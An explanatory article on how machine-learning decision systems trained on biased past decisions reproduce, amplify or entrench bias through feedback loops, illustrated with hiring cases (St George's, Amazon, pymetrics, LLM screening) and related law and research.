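# Feedback loops in which AI systems trained on biased decisions reproduce and entrench bias

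## What a bias feedback loop is

A bias feedback loop is a cycle in which an automated system's biased decisions change something its later decisions depend on, which carries the bias into the next round. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software fits a statistical rule, called a model, to past cases and then applies it to new ones. Employers use such models to shortlist applicants, lenders to approve loans, courts to assess defendants, and websites to choose which advertisements and news stories a visitor sees. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) attributes much of the problem to developers usually optimising models for accuracy and efficiency, while the people affected also expect them to be fair.

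The past cases a model learns from are often records of decisions made by people with prejudices. The model can therefore learn to discriminate without anyone intending it. A feedback loop also requires the model's own decisions to feed back into its data.

### One shortlist, followed round the cycle

An imaginary company receives 1,000 applications a year for the same junior job, from 500 men and 500 women who are all equally able. Its managers read the CVs and invite half of the applicants to interview. They favour men, perhaps without noticing, and invite 300 men (60%) and 200 women (40%). The personnel database stores every CV with one word, "invited" or "rejected".

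The company now trains a model on that year's records. The facts the model uses about each applicant are its features, and the recorded answer it has to predict, here "invited", is the label. The company deletes the column for sex because sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. For simplicity, suppose that the only remaining feature is whether the CV shows a career break. 150 of the men and 350 of the women have had one. A career break is therefore a proxy for sex, meaning a recorded variable that stands in for another.

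No manager penalized anyone for a career break. But the managers invited more men, and most applicants without a break are men. As a result, 54% of the applicants without a break got an interview (210 men and 60 women out of 500), compared with 46% of those with one. The model therefore gives every applicant without a break a score of 0.54 and every applicant with one a score of 0.46.

The company sets a threshold of 0.5 and interviews every applicant whose score reaches it. All 500 applicants without a career break now get an interview, and nobody else does. The invitation rate rises to 70% for men and falls to 30% for women. The past decisions only slightly favored applicants without breaks, but the threshold excludes everyone who has had one, including 150 men.

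These invitations are added to the database as the next year's records. The model is then retrained, meaning it is fitted again on data that now include results from its own period of use. In the two years of data combined, 77% of applicants without a break got an interview, compared with 23% of those with one. A year later, the figures are 85% and 15%. The shortlist is the same every time, but the data appear to support it more strongly each year, and all of the added evidence comes from the model.

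Real systems are more complicated, since they use many features and managers can overrule them. Baumann also points out that the features may be poor measures of what they stand for, or may leave out something important. The label can be a proxy too. One of his examples is a widely used American health care algorithm whose developers treated the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need, so fewer Black patients got the extra support they needed.

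### What "bias" means

In statistics, bias is error that leans consistently in one direction. The company's first model produces figures of 0.54 and 0.46, which exactly predict what the managers did but are wrong as measures of ability, because the applicants are equally able. A developer who checks the model against the records will not find this error, because the records contain the same bias.

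People also use "bias" to mean unequal treatment of similar individuals. For example, a company might give two applicants with the same skills different answers because one of them spent a year looking after a parent. Researchers who study individual fairness compare people who are similar on a chosen measure, so whether a decision counts as biased depends on that measure. The company could reply that the career break makes the two applicants dissimilar.

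Bias can also mean unequal results between groups, such as when 70% of men are invited but only 30% of women. The comparison can cover mistakes as well as selections. Baumann recounts the best-known case, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US criminal justice system. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

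US employment law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as the managers did when they preferred men. Disparate impact means that a practice which is neutral on its face, such as a rule against career breaks, disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the established steps in a disparate impact claim. The worker first shows a significant statistical disparity and the specific policy that caused it. The employer then answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission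 (EEOC), the federal agency in charge of these rules. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that under the 1964 Civil Rights Act, any screening device, whether an older test or an automated CV screen, should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

The usual yardstick for such a disparity is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

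- under the managers, 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67
- under the model, 30% ÷ 70% = 0.43

Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies would generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and both shortlists fall below that threshold. The rule has since lost its official standing. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the standards, though liability for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act remains. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that the commission has approved a final rule.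 The ratio is still useful for measuring the size of a gap, but not for identifying its cause.

### Copying, enlarging and outlasting

A model can reproduce, amplify or entrench an existing bias, and writers on feedback loops often don't distinguish between these effects. Reproduction is copying the bias. If the company had kept the sex column and chosen applicants at random, using each applicant's score as their probability of selection, men would have had a 60% chance and women 40%, and the impact ratio would have stayed at 0.67. Amplification is making the bias larger, as when the ratio drops to 0.43. Entrenchment is making the bias last after its original cause has gone. If the old managers retired and their successors had no preference for men, the shortlist would stay the same, because the successors' judgements would never be added to the records.

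In this example, the threshold amplified the gap in a single step, before any retraining. If the company had used a lottery weighted by the career-break scores instead of a threshold, the ratio would have risen to 0.94, because a career break is only a weak proxy for sex. So a large gap in a model's output is poor evidence of a loop, and a loop does not necessarily make a gap larger.

### The test for a loop

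A feedback loop exists if different decisions in this round would change the data, people or model in the next round.

For the company the answer is yes. If it had ignored the scores in the model's first year and tossed a coin for each applicant, the retrained model would have produced scores of about 0.52 and 0.48 in place of 0.77 and 0.23. (One year of coin tosses would not clear out the old prejudice, since 0.52 still passes the threshold. The test does not require that it should.)

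Now suppose the company had trained its model once, on the managers' records, and never updated it. The model would produce the same lopsided shortlist every year, with the same ratio of 0.43. However biased, it would be repeating an old mistake rather than creating a feedback loop, as long as its decisions didn't change later applicants or their CVs. Replacing this frozen model with a sound one would solve the problem, whereas fixing the retrained system would also require changing what each year's decisions add to the records.

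Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop either. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a system has memory but no feedback if new examples are added to its data regardless of its decisions. This would be true of the company's system if managers graded every CV without seeing the model's score and the developers trained only on those grades. Prejudiced managers could keep such a system biased for decades, but the bias would come from the managers each time rather than from the model's earlier scores.

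The same caution applies to evidence from real systems. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS compare the errors for two groups of defendants. They are evidence of a disparity, but they do not establish whether the tool's classifications later changed the data, the defendants or the tool.

### Five routes back into the system

Pagan and colleagues took their framework from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how connected systems change over time. They describe automated decision-making as a chain that starts with a person from the wider population, who has a real quality θ that matters for the decision, such as the ability to repay a loan. Nobody can observe θ directly, and the features *x* and the label *y* measure it imperfectly. The model turns *x* into a prediction *ŷ*, and in the simplest case the decision *d* is favourable whenever *ŷ* reaches a threshold. The chain is a closed loop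 if *d* affects an earlier link, and an open loop if it doesn't. Each closed loop is named after the link that *d* affects.

In a **sampling loop**, the decision changes who comes forward next time. For example, speech recognition products have been documented to work less well for non-native speakers. In a hypothetical case where those users give up, new recordings would come only from native speakers, and the next version might work even worse for non-native speakers.

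In an **individual loop**, the decision changes the person, and so θ itself. For example, a news site that keeps recommending one kind of article may shift the reader's political opinions. Self-fulfilling expectations, in which people come to fit the judgement made of them, also work this way.

In a **feature loop**, the decision changes the person's record, whether or not the person has changed. A borrower who repays a loan ends up with a higher credit score, and one who defaults ends up with a lower score. An applicant the lender turned down has no chance to earn the increase. The loop doesn't require retraining the model, because the changed score goes into the next application.

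In a **model loop**, the decision changes the data that developers use to train or check the next model. A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to, a problem known as selective labels. Police who use past records to decide where to patrol will add more records from the same streets. The company's shortlist is an extreme case because its label, "invited", records the decision itself.

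In an **outcome loop**, the decision changes the result it was supposed to predict. A lender who thinks a borrower is risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes only if the lender reuses the outcome, for instance by retraining a model on it.

Different types of loop can be hard to tell apart from outside. When a college publishes its admission rule, some candidates study harder and become better prepared, which is an individual loop, while others only train for the entrance test, which is a feature loop. Both groups will get higher marks. Pagan and colleagues call loops of this kind "adversarial" because people respond strategically to the rule. Several loops can also run at once, and lending can involve all five. The classification covered every example they found in 24 recent papers, but the research is uneven, since only one of those papers dealt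 with an outcome loop.

### Which way a loop pushes

A feedback loop does not necessarily make bias worse. Pagan and colleagues linked each of the five loops to a kind of bias in the data, then simulated the loops one at a time. Their simulated platform had 1,000 users in two groups and one item to recommend. The system recommended the item to users whose predicted interest was above 0.5, and it retrained after every round.

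| Loop | Kind of bias it acts on | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Representation: the data under-represent part of the population | Users without a recommendation left; group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | Historical: the data are accurate, but earlier unfair treatment shaped the people in them | Interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened |
| Feature | Measurement: features or labels track the real quality less well for some people | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest, by 0.2, disappeared |
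| Model | Representation | Errors vanished quickly for group 1 and much more slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | Measurement | Predictions settled about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2 |

The researchers conclude that loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias. The simulation is weak evidence about real platforms, because much of each result follows from an assumption. Group 2 dwindled, for example, partly because the researchers had newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share of users. But the simulation does establish that a loop can either increase or reduce bias. The sampling loop began with two groups of almost equal size and ended with a severe imbalance, so a loop can create a bias that was not there at the start. The feature loop removed an existing bias.

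The terms "positive" and "negative" are little help in describing these loops because writers use them differently. Engineers call a loop positive when it amplifies its input and negative when it dampens it. Other writers call any loop with bad consequences negative, including some that engineers would call positive. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system settles into a stable state and whether that state is desirable.

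The feature loop helped because each round added accurate new information about the users whom the system had underestimated. The model loop added little such information, because the platform learned whether a user was interested in an item only after recommending it, and it seldom recommended the item to group 2. The errors for group 2 eventually shrank only because random noise in the data occasionally lifted a few of its users over the threshold. This cannot happen at the imaginary company. No applicant with a career break ever gets an interview there, so nothing in the company's records can show that the rule is a mistake.

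## How a model copies discrimination from past decisions

The label in the imaginary company's records was "invited", so the model estimates the probability that the managers would have invited a person with a given set of features. The managers' decisions depended on exam results, the team's needs that year, and a preference for men, so that probability reflects all three. The fitting procedure cannot separate these influences, because the database records an invitation given for a bad reason in the same way as any other.

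Choosing a different label helps only if the new label is sound. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. People who live far from work are late more often because of traffic and unreliable public transport. If immigrants are on average poorer and live farther from work, the label puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

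### Why deleting a column leaves the bias in place

Deleting the column for sex does not change the labels. Women still received fewer invitations, and the fitting procedure attributes the difference to whichever remaining columns correlate with sex. In the imaginary company's data, the career break was the only such column.

Real CVs contain better proxies. Some, such as a degree from a women's college, identify a person's sex almost with certainty. Weak clues can also reveal it when combined. If each of many features appears on 60% of men's CVs and 40% of women's, independently of the others, a guess based on one feature is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of 11 features is right 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. Features on real CVs overlap, so accuracy climbs more slowly, but a screening model may use tens of thousands of them. A model fitted to "invited"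 gives each feature a small weight and adds up the weights, which has the same effect as a vote without anyone designing one.

Developers can't just delete every column that correlates with sex, since many of them, such as years of experience, also bear on the job.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case is from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s and 1980s, the school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to do the first round of selection. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, that the aim was to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen based the program on an analysis of how staff made their choices and adjusted it by hand until,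 by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth, and the program used it in its score. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson estimate that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That number equals about an eighth of the interviews the school gave.

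Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the problem in late 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. As Collier recalls in *A Racist Episode*, he asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When they changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would call an applicant with 19 for interview and reject one with 37. Evans told him the program penalised non-Caucasian applicants much more heavily than women. Evans had already raised concerns in 1984, and his manager had told him to keep the matter confidential. A senior committee had also reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong.

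Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions but chose not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. It particularly criticised the staff, because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report the bias. It recommended that everyone involved in selection should find out what such a program contains, that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage, and that the application form should include a question about racial origin so that schools could monitor their decisions. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised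 its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

Lowry and Macpherson stress that Franglen's program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The program's close match with the panel showed how well Franglen had copied the panel's judgements, but nobody examined the judgements themselves. The school was not unusually prejudiced. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, where nobody had written down the selectors' preferences as a formula.

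The case is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because neither account describes anyone refitting the program to its own selections. But the program could preserve the panel's old preferences even if the panel changed, because once it made all the first-round decisions, fairer selectors would have had no effect on who reached an interview. The program also made the preferences easier to prove, since it allowed a test that nobody can run on a committee. Collier could see the effect of race and sex on an otherwise identical applicant by changing two entries on a screen.

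### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the standard example of a model that found proxies by itself. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models scored applicants from one to five stars using some 50,000 terms that had appeared on past candidates' CVs. The training data were CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

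By 2015 the company had realised that the system's ratings for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

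Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but other terms could still have had the same effect, and a verb is much harder to spot as a proxy than the name of a women's college. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results seemed almost random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

A mostly male pool of applicants is not enough to produce the bias, although commentators often give it as the explanation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, which hires 10% of each. If a model is trained to distinguish the successful applicants from the unsuccessful ones, sex will not help it predict who was hired. Now suppose the developers instead train it to distinguish the 100 people hired, 90 of whom are men, from 100 CVs drawn at random from a population with equal numbers of men and women. In these data 64% of the men are employees,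 compared with 17% of the women. The model will give women lower scores even though the company hired men and women at the same rate.

Dastin does not say which outcome Amazon's models predicted, so the penalty could have come from biased hiring, from this second kind of comparison, or from both. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union favours the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. She argues that software that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce, and adds that presumably few Amazon engineers had attended the women's colleges.

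It is also unclear whether the tool harmed any applicant. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations, which Amazon did not dispute, but never relied solely on them. Because the company abandoned the tool, the case shows how a model can acquire a bias but provides no evidence that the bias fed back into later data.

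### When a threshold widens the gap and when it closes it

A threshold can close a gap between groups, but it can also widen one, as the imaginary company's did between men and women. Suppose managers have been hiring 60% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally qualified applicants from group B. Suppose also that proxies reveal every applicant's group and the CVs contain nothing else useful. The model then gives each member of group A a predicted chance of 60% and each member of group B a chance of 40%. If it recommends anyone with a chance above 50%, it recommends all of group A and none of group B, and the impact ratio falls from 0.67 to zero.

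The model does what its developers trained it to do. Recommending only group A matches 60% of the managers' decisions (the 300 people they hired from group A and the 300 they rejected from group B), while recommending everyone would match only 50%. A developer who chooses the rule with the fewest errors against the records will therefore shut out group B.

Suppose instead that the managers hired 80% of group A and 60% of group B. They favoured group A by the same 20 percentage points, but both predicted chances are now above the threshold, so the model recommends everybody and the gap disappears. This is again the most accurate rule, since it matches 70% of the past decisions, while recommending only group A would match 60%.

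The managers hired 700 people in this second case, but the model recommends 1,000. If the company has only 700 jobs, it will have to hire in order of score, so it will take all 500 members of group A and then 200 of the 500 in group B.

| Managers' hiring rates (A, B) | Model takes everyone above 50% | Model fills only as many jobs as the managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
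| 80%, 60% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 40% |
| 40%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 60%, 0% |

If the number of jobs is fixed, the gap widens in all three cases, so the equality in the middle row holds only if the employer can hire everyone who passes. The example still shows that a model can be less biased than the people whose decisions it learned from, and some economists think this happens often.

### Can a model be fairer than its teachers?

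The economist Bo Cowgill has developed the most detailed version of this objection. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistency in human decisions can rescue a model from human bias. In his theory, a recruiter chooses one of two candidates for an interview. The better candidate would pass with probability *p₁* and the weaker one with probability *p₀*. The recruiter earns a reward *r* if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a private satisfaction *b* from choosing the weaker type. A random shock *η*, due to mood, the weather or anything else unrelated to the candidates, affects each choice. The recruiter picks the better candidate when

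*r p₁ + η > r p₀ + b*

Let *q* be the share of occasions on which a recruiter interviews the better type of candidate. The theory concerns recruiters biased enough that *q* is no more than one half. A developer then trains a model to predict which candidates get a job offer, using data that record a zero for anyone who failed the interview or never had one. With enough data, the model's estimate approaches *q p₁* for the better type and (1 − *q*) *p₀* for the weaker type, where *p₁* and *p₀* are each type's chance of passing an interview. The employer always interviews the type with the higher estimate.

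Which candidate the model picks depends on *q*. Suppose the better candidate passes 60% of interviews and the weaker one 30%. If recruiters pick the better candidate 40% of the time, the estimates are 0.24 and 0.18, so the model picks the better candidate every time. If they do so only 20% of the time, the estimates are 0.12 and 0.24, so the model picks the weaker candidate every time and does worse than the recruiters. The model picks the better candidate when *q* is above *p₀* / (*p₀* + *p₁*), which is one third in this example. The larger the difference in quality, the less often recruiters have to pick the better candidate for the model to do so. If the weaker candidate passed only 10% of interviews, the threshold would fall to one seventh.

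Even when the model chooses correctly, it underestimates the better type's advantage, estimating the ratio of the two pass rates at 1.33 when it is actually 2. Cowgill concludes that a model trained on biased records can reduce the bias but can't eliminate it unless the recruiters were choosing at random. He also notes that models fit the historical data best where recruiters were most consistent in their bias. A developer who insists on a close fit will therefore tend to avoid the cases where a model could help most. St George's illustrates this danger, since Franglen aimed to match the panel's decisions closely.

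The theory depends on which outcome is used as the label. The recruiter decides who gets an interview, but somebody else decides who passes it, so the offers contain some information that the recruiter's bias did not determine. If the label had been "got an interview", the model in the first numerical example would have compared 0.4 with 0.6 and chosen the weaker candidate every time. The interviewers must also be reasonably fair. Cowgill shows that if they undervalue the better type by enough, no amount of inconsistency in the earlier choices will help.

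He tested the idea at a large company that was recruiting software engineers at one location. The company trained a model on four years of applications, with "received an offer" as the label. The developers did not try to correct for past bias, though the data generally left out names and demographic details. Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 applicants and estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these 800 and sent the other half through the usual human screening. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

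Human screeners working alone interviewed about half of the applicants the model had approved. Automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected, and the rest withdrew. Of the added candidates, 37% passed their interviews. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The added candidates were more often women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral or previous experience.

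This is good evidence that a model trained on biased records can widen access in at least one real company, but not that models usually do so. The model could grant an interview but never deny one, so the experiment did not show who would have lost out if the model had replaced the screeners entirely. The company also had more vacancies than qualified applicants, so a generous threshold would not keep anyone else from getting a job. Cowgill states that the gains came from candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise is blank in the 2020 draft.

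Other field experiments support the same conclusion. Avery reports that showing evaluators an AI score closed a gap in their assessments that disadvantaged female applicants for technology jobs. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the labour market substantially better than human recruiters did.

Cowgill's work also matters for the Amazon story, because a model can put a negative weight on a characteristic and still help the people who have it if human screeners penalised them more. Dastin's report gives no selection rates for the tool or for Amazon's recruiters, so the penalty on "women's" shows that the tool was biased, but not whether it was more biased than the recruiters.

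### One vendor and 156 employers

Cowgill studied one model at one company, but many employers buy their models from the same few vendors. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of one such vendor, pymetrics. The records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

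Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The training label was therefore roughly whether someone currently worked in the role, which depended on whom the employer had hired and who had stayed. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat the 41.8% of applications that pymetrics did not recommend as rejections, because with an average of 2,404 applications per position a recruiter was unlikely to look at them.

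The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and its overall figures look acceptable. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), which is above 0.8.

An average over many jobs can hide large gaps in individual ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 80% of Black applicants for the warehouse and 40% for finance, and 60% of white applicants for each. If equal numbers from each group apply for each job, both groups have an overall rate of 60%, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 1, but in finance alone the ratio is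 0.67.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated a ratio for each position. They counted adverse impact when the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
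| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the model had matched the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The true totals may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. The study shows that the models had unequal effects, but not that the inequality came from the employers' past decisions. It also does not compare pymetrics with what the employers would have used instead, so it cannot show whether the models were worse than human screeners.

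The researchers also measured how often people were rejected from every position they applied to. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. The researchers' own, more careful baseline used each position's actual rejection rate. Rejection from every position was more common than under this baseline, however many positions people applied to. For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce.

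Shared models explain little of this. Although 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. More often, different models gave similar weights to the same game results. Pymetrics stored and reused those results for 330 days, so an applicant who did badly could not retake the games during that time.

Applying more widely would have lowered applicants' risk of being rejected everywhere. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the simulation limited people to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent of one another, ten applications would have been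 enough.

Part of the pattern may arise because some people are weaker candidates for most of these jobs, so even accurate, separately built models would tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether models that rejected the same person were making the same mistake or judging correctly.

A feedback loop could arise if an employer hires the people a model recommends and then uses them as examples to train the next model. The study also did not test whether this happened at any of the 156 employers, so its figures are evidence about deployed models at only one stage of the cycle.

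### Is it worse if everyone uses the same model?

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the danger is overstated, but their paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, addresses the general argument rather than the pymetrics figures.

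Their main reply concerns the number of jobs. Suppose that 90 firms each want to hire one of 100 candidates. Ten people will end up without a job whether the firms share a ranking or each make their own. The candidate who comes second on a shared list will still be hired, because the top candidate can take only one job. Shared algorithms leave more people jobless only if every firm hires everyone above a fixed score. Separate algorithms would then lead to more hires in total, so the two cases being compared would have different numbers of jobs.

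Rejection by pymetrics is hard to treat as exclusion from work. The models applied a fixed cutoff score of 0.5, but the employers still had a certain number of posts to fill, so each person screened out left more room for somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan add that passing a screen does little for a person who doesn't get the job.

A shared algorithm might still exclude different people than a mix of algorithms would, and in particular the members of one group. Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm isn't always more likely to shut out a whole group, even though it seems far more likely that one algorithm is biased against a group than that 90 separate ones all are. A person can lose without coming last on any firm's list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second will be jobless if each firm has a different favourite. If every available algorithm puts one group or another at the very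 bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mix might not. If no algorithm is that extreme, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mix still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan also note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

The critics' best remaining argument is that being rejected now can make later rejection more likely. A person who fails at every employer this year may have a gap on their CV next year, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment reduces the chance of later interviews. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a decent algorithm would take account of new credentials and recent performance, so its rankings would change. The pymetrics data can't settle whether real algorithms' rankings change enough, because they show who failed the screen but not who found work.

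Hedden and Raghavan take an objection about exploration more seriously. Exploration means making some choices to learn from them rather than because they look best on present evidence. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. In the monoculture, everyone saw all the earlier results, while in the alternative, separate groups saw only their own. The monoculture failed more often to identify the better option. If that option does badly at first by chance, everyone who shares the record stops trying it, so no new results correct the mistake. Separate groups are less likely to all have the same bad luck.

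A single algorithm could deliberately explore, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that its users would accept this, because each recruiter wants the best candidate available today.

### Screening with language models

The newest form of shared screening uses large language models, which learn from huge collections of text rather than from one employer's records. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten openly available models from different companies. They gave each model a job advert and asked which of two invented candidates to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

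After training only to predict text, the models excluded 5.6% of candidates. After post-training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, they excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which an employer would want. But the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The experiment used short invented profiles and forced a choice between two people, so the percentages are a poor guide to real recruitment. They do show that models from ten separate companies can be biased in the same direction.

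Models are not always biased in the direction that past hiring would suggest. Most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested slightly favoured women and Black candidates. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* also found that leading models favoured women, but that they put Black men at a disadvantage compared with equally qualified applicants. Models that simply copied employers' old preferences would be unlikely to favour women so consistently. For one family of models, Bone and colleagues could compare versions saved at successive stages of post-training. They traced the increased bias against older candidates to the stage in which developers train the model on examples of good answers.

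## What developers and annotators contribute

Besides post-training a model, developers choose its data, the label it learns to predict and the tests it must pass before release. Annotators, who label examples by hand, supply many of the recorded answers in the data. Either group can add bias that was not in the historical records. Some critics of the AI industry also argue that the make-up of development teams carries bias from one generation of systems to the next.

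### The argument from homogeneous teams

An early statement of this argument comes from West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, a report for the AI Now Institute at New York University. They call discrimination in the workforce and bias in AI systems "two versions of the same problem" and describe a "discrimination feedback loop" between them. They do not set the argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

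1. The people who build AI systems are unrepresentative of the people those systems affect.
2. A team that lacks members of some group overlooks some of the harms its system does to that group.
3. The finished system therefore puts the missing group at a disadvantage.
4. Members of that group then stay out of the field or leave it, so the next team also lacks them.

Unrepresentative teams and overlooked harms could explain why a system is biased. They form a feedback loop only if the system's bias also affects who joins the next team.

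### Who builds AI systems

Women are a minority in every recent count, though the counts cover different populations.

| Population | Women's share |
|---|---|
| US master's graduates in AI software subjects, 2024 | 36% |
| AI roles at companies outside the AI industry | 31% |
| AI authors and inventors in the US, 2025 | 28% |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27% |
| US hires into jobs requiring AI skills, 2025 | 26% |
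| Technology-related executive posts at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% |

The figures for graduates, authors and inventors come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Women's share of authors and inventors ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia, and had stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country. The other figures come from LinkedIn. Carrier Management (2026) gives the comparison between AI companies and others, and *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026) reports the rest. WomenTech Network notes that the 26% counts new hires, not all employees. Women made up 50% of hires into other jobs.

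Figures on race are scarcer, and companies are publishing fewer of them. West and colleagues reported that 2.5% of Google's workforce was Black. By 2024, 5.7% of its US employees were Black, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). Google and Microsoft did not publish 2025 reports, and Microsoft told ESG Dive (2025) that it would use stories and videos instead. The earlier reports covered whole companies, so they gave little information about AI teams.

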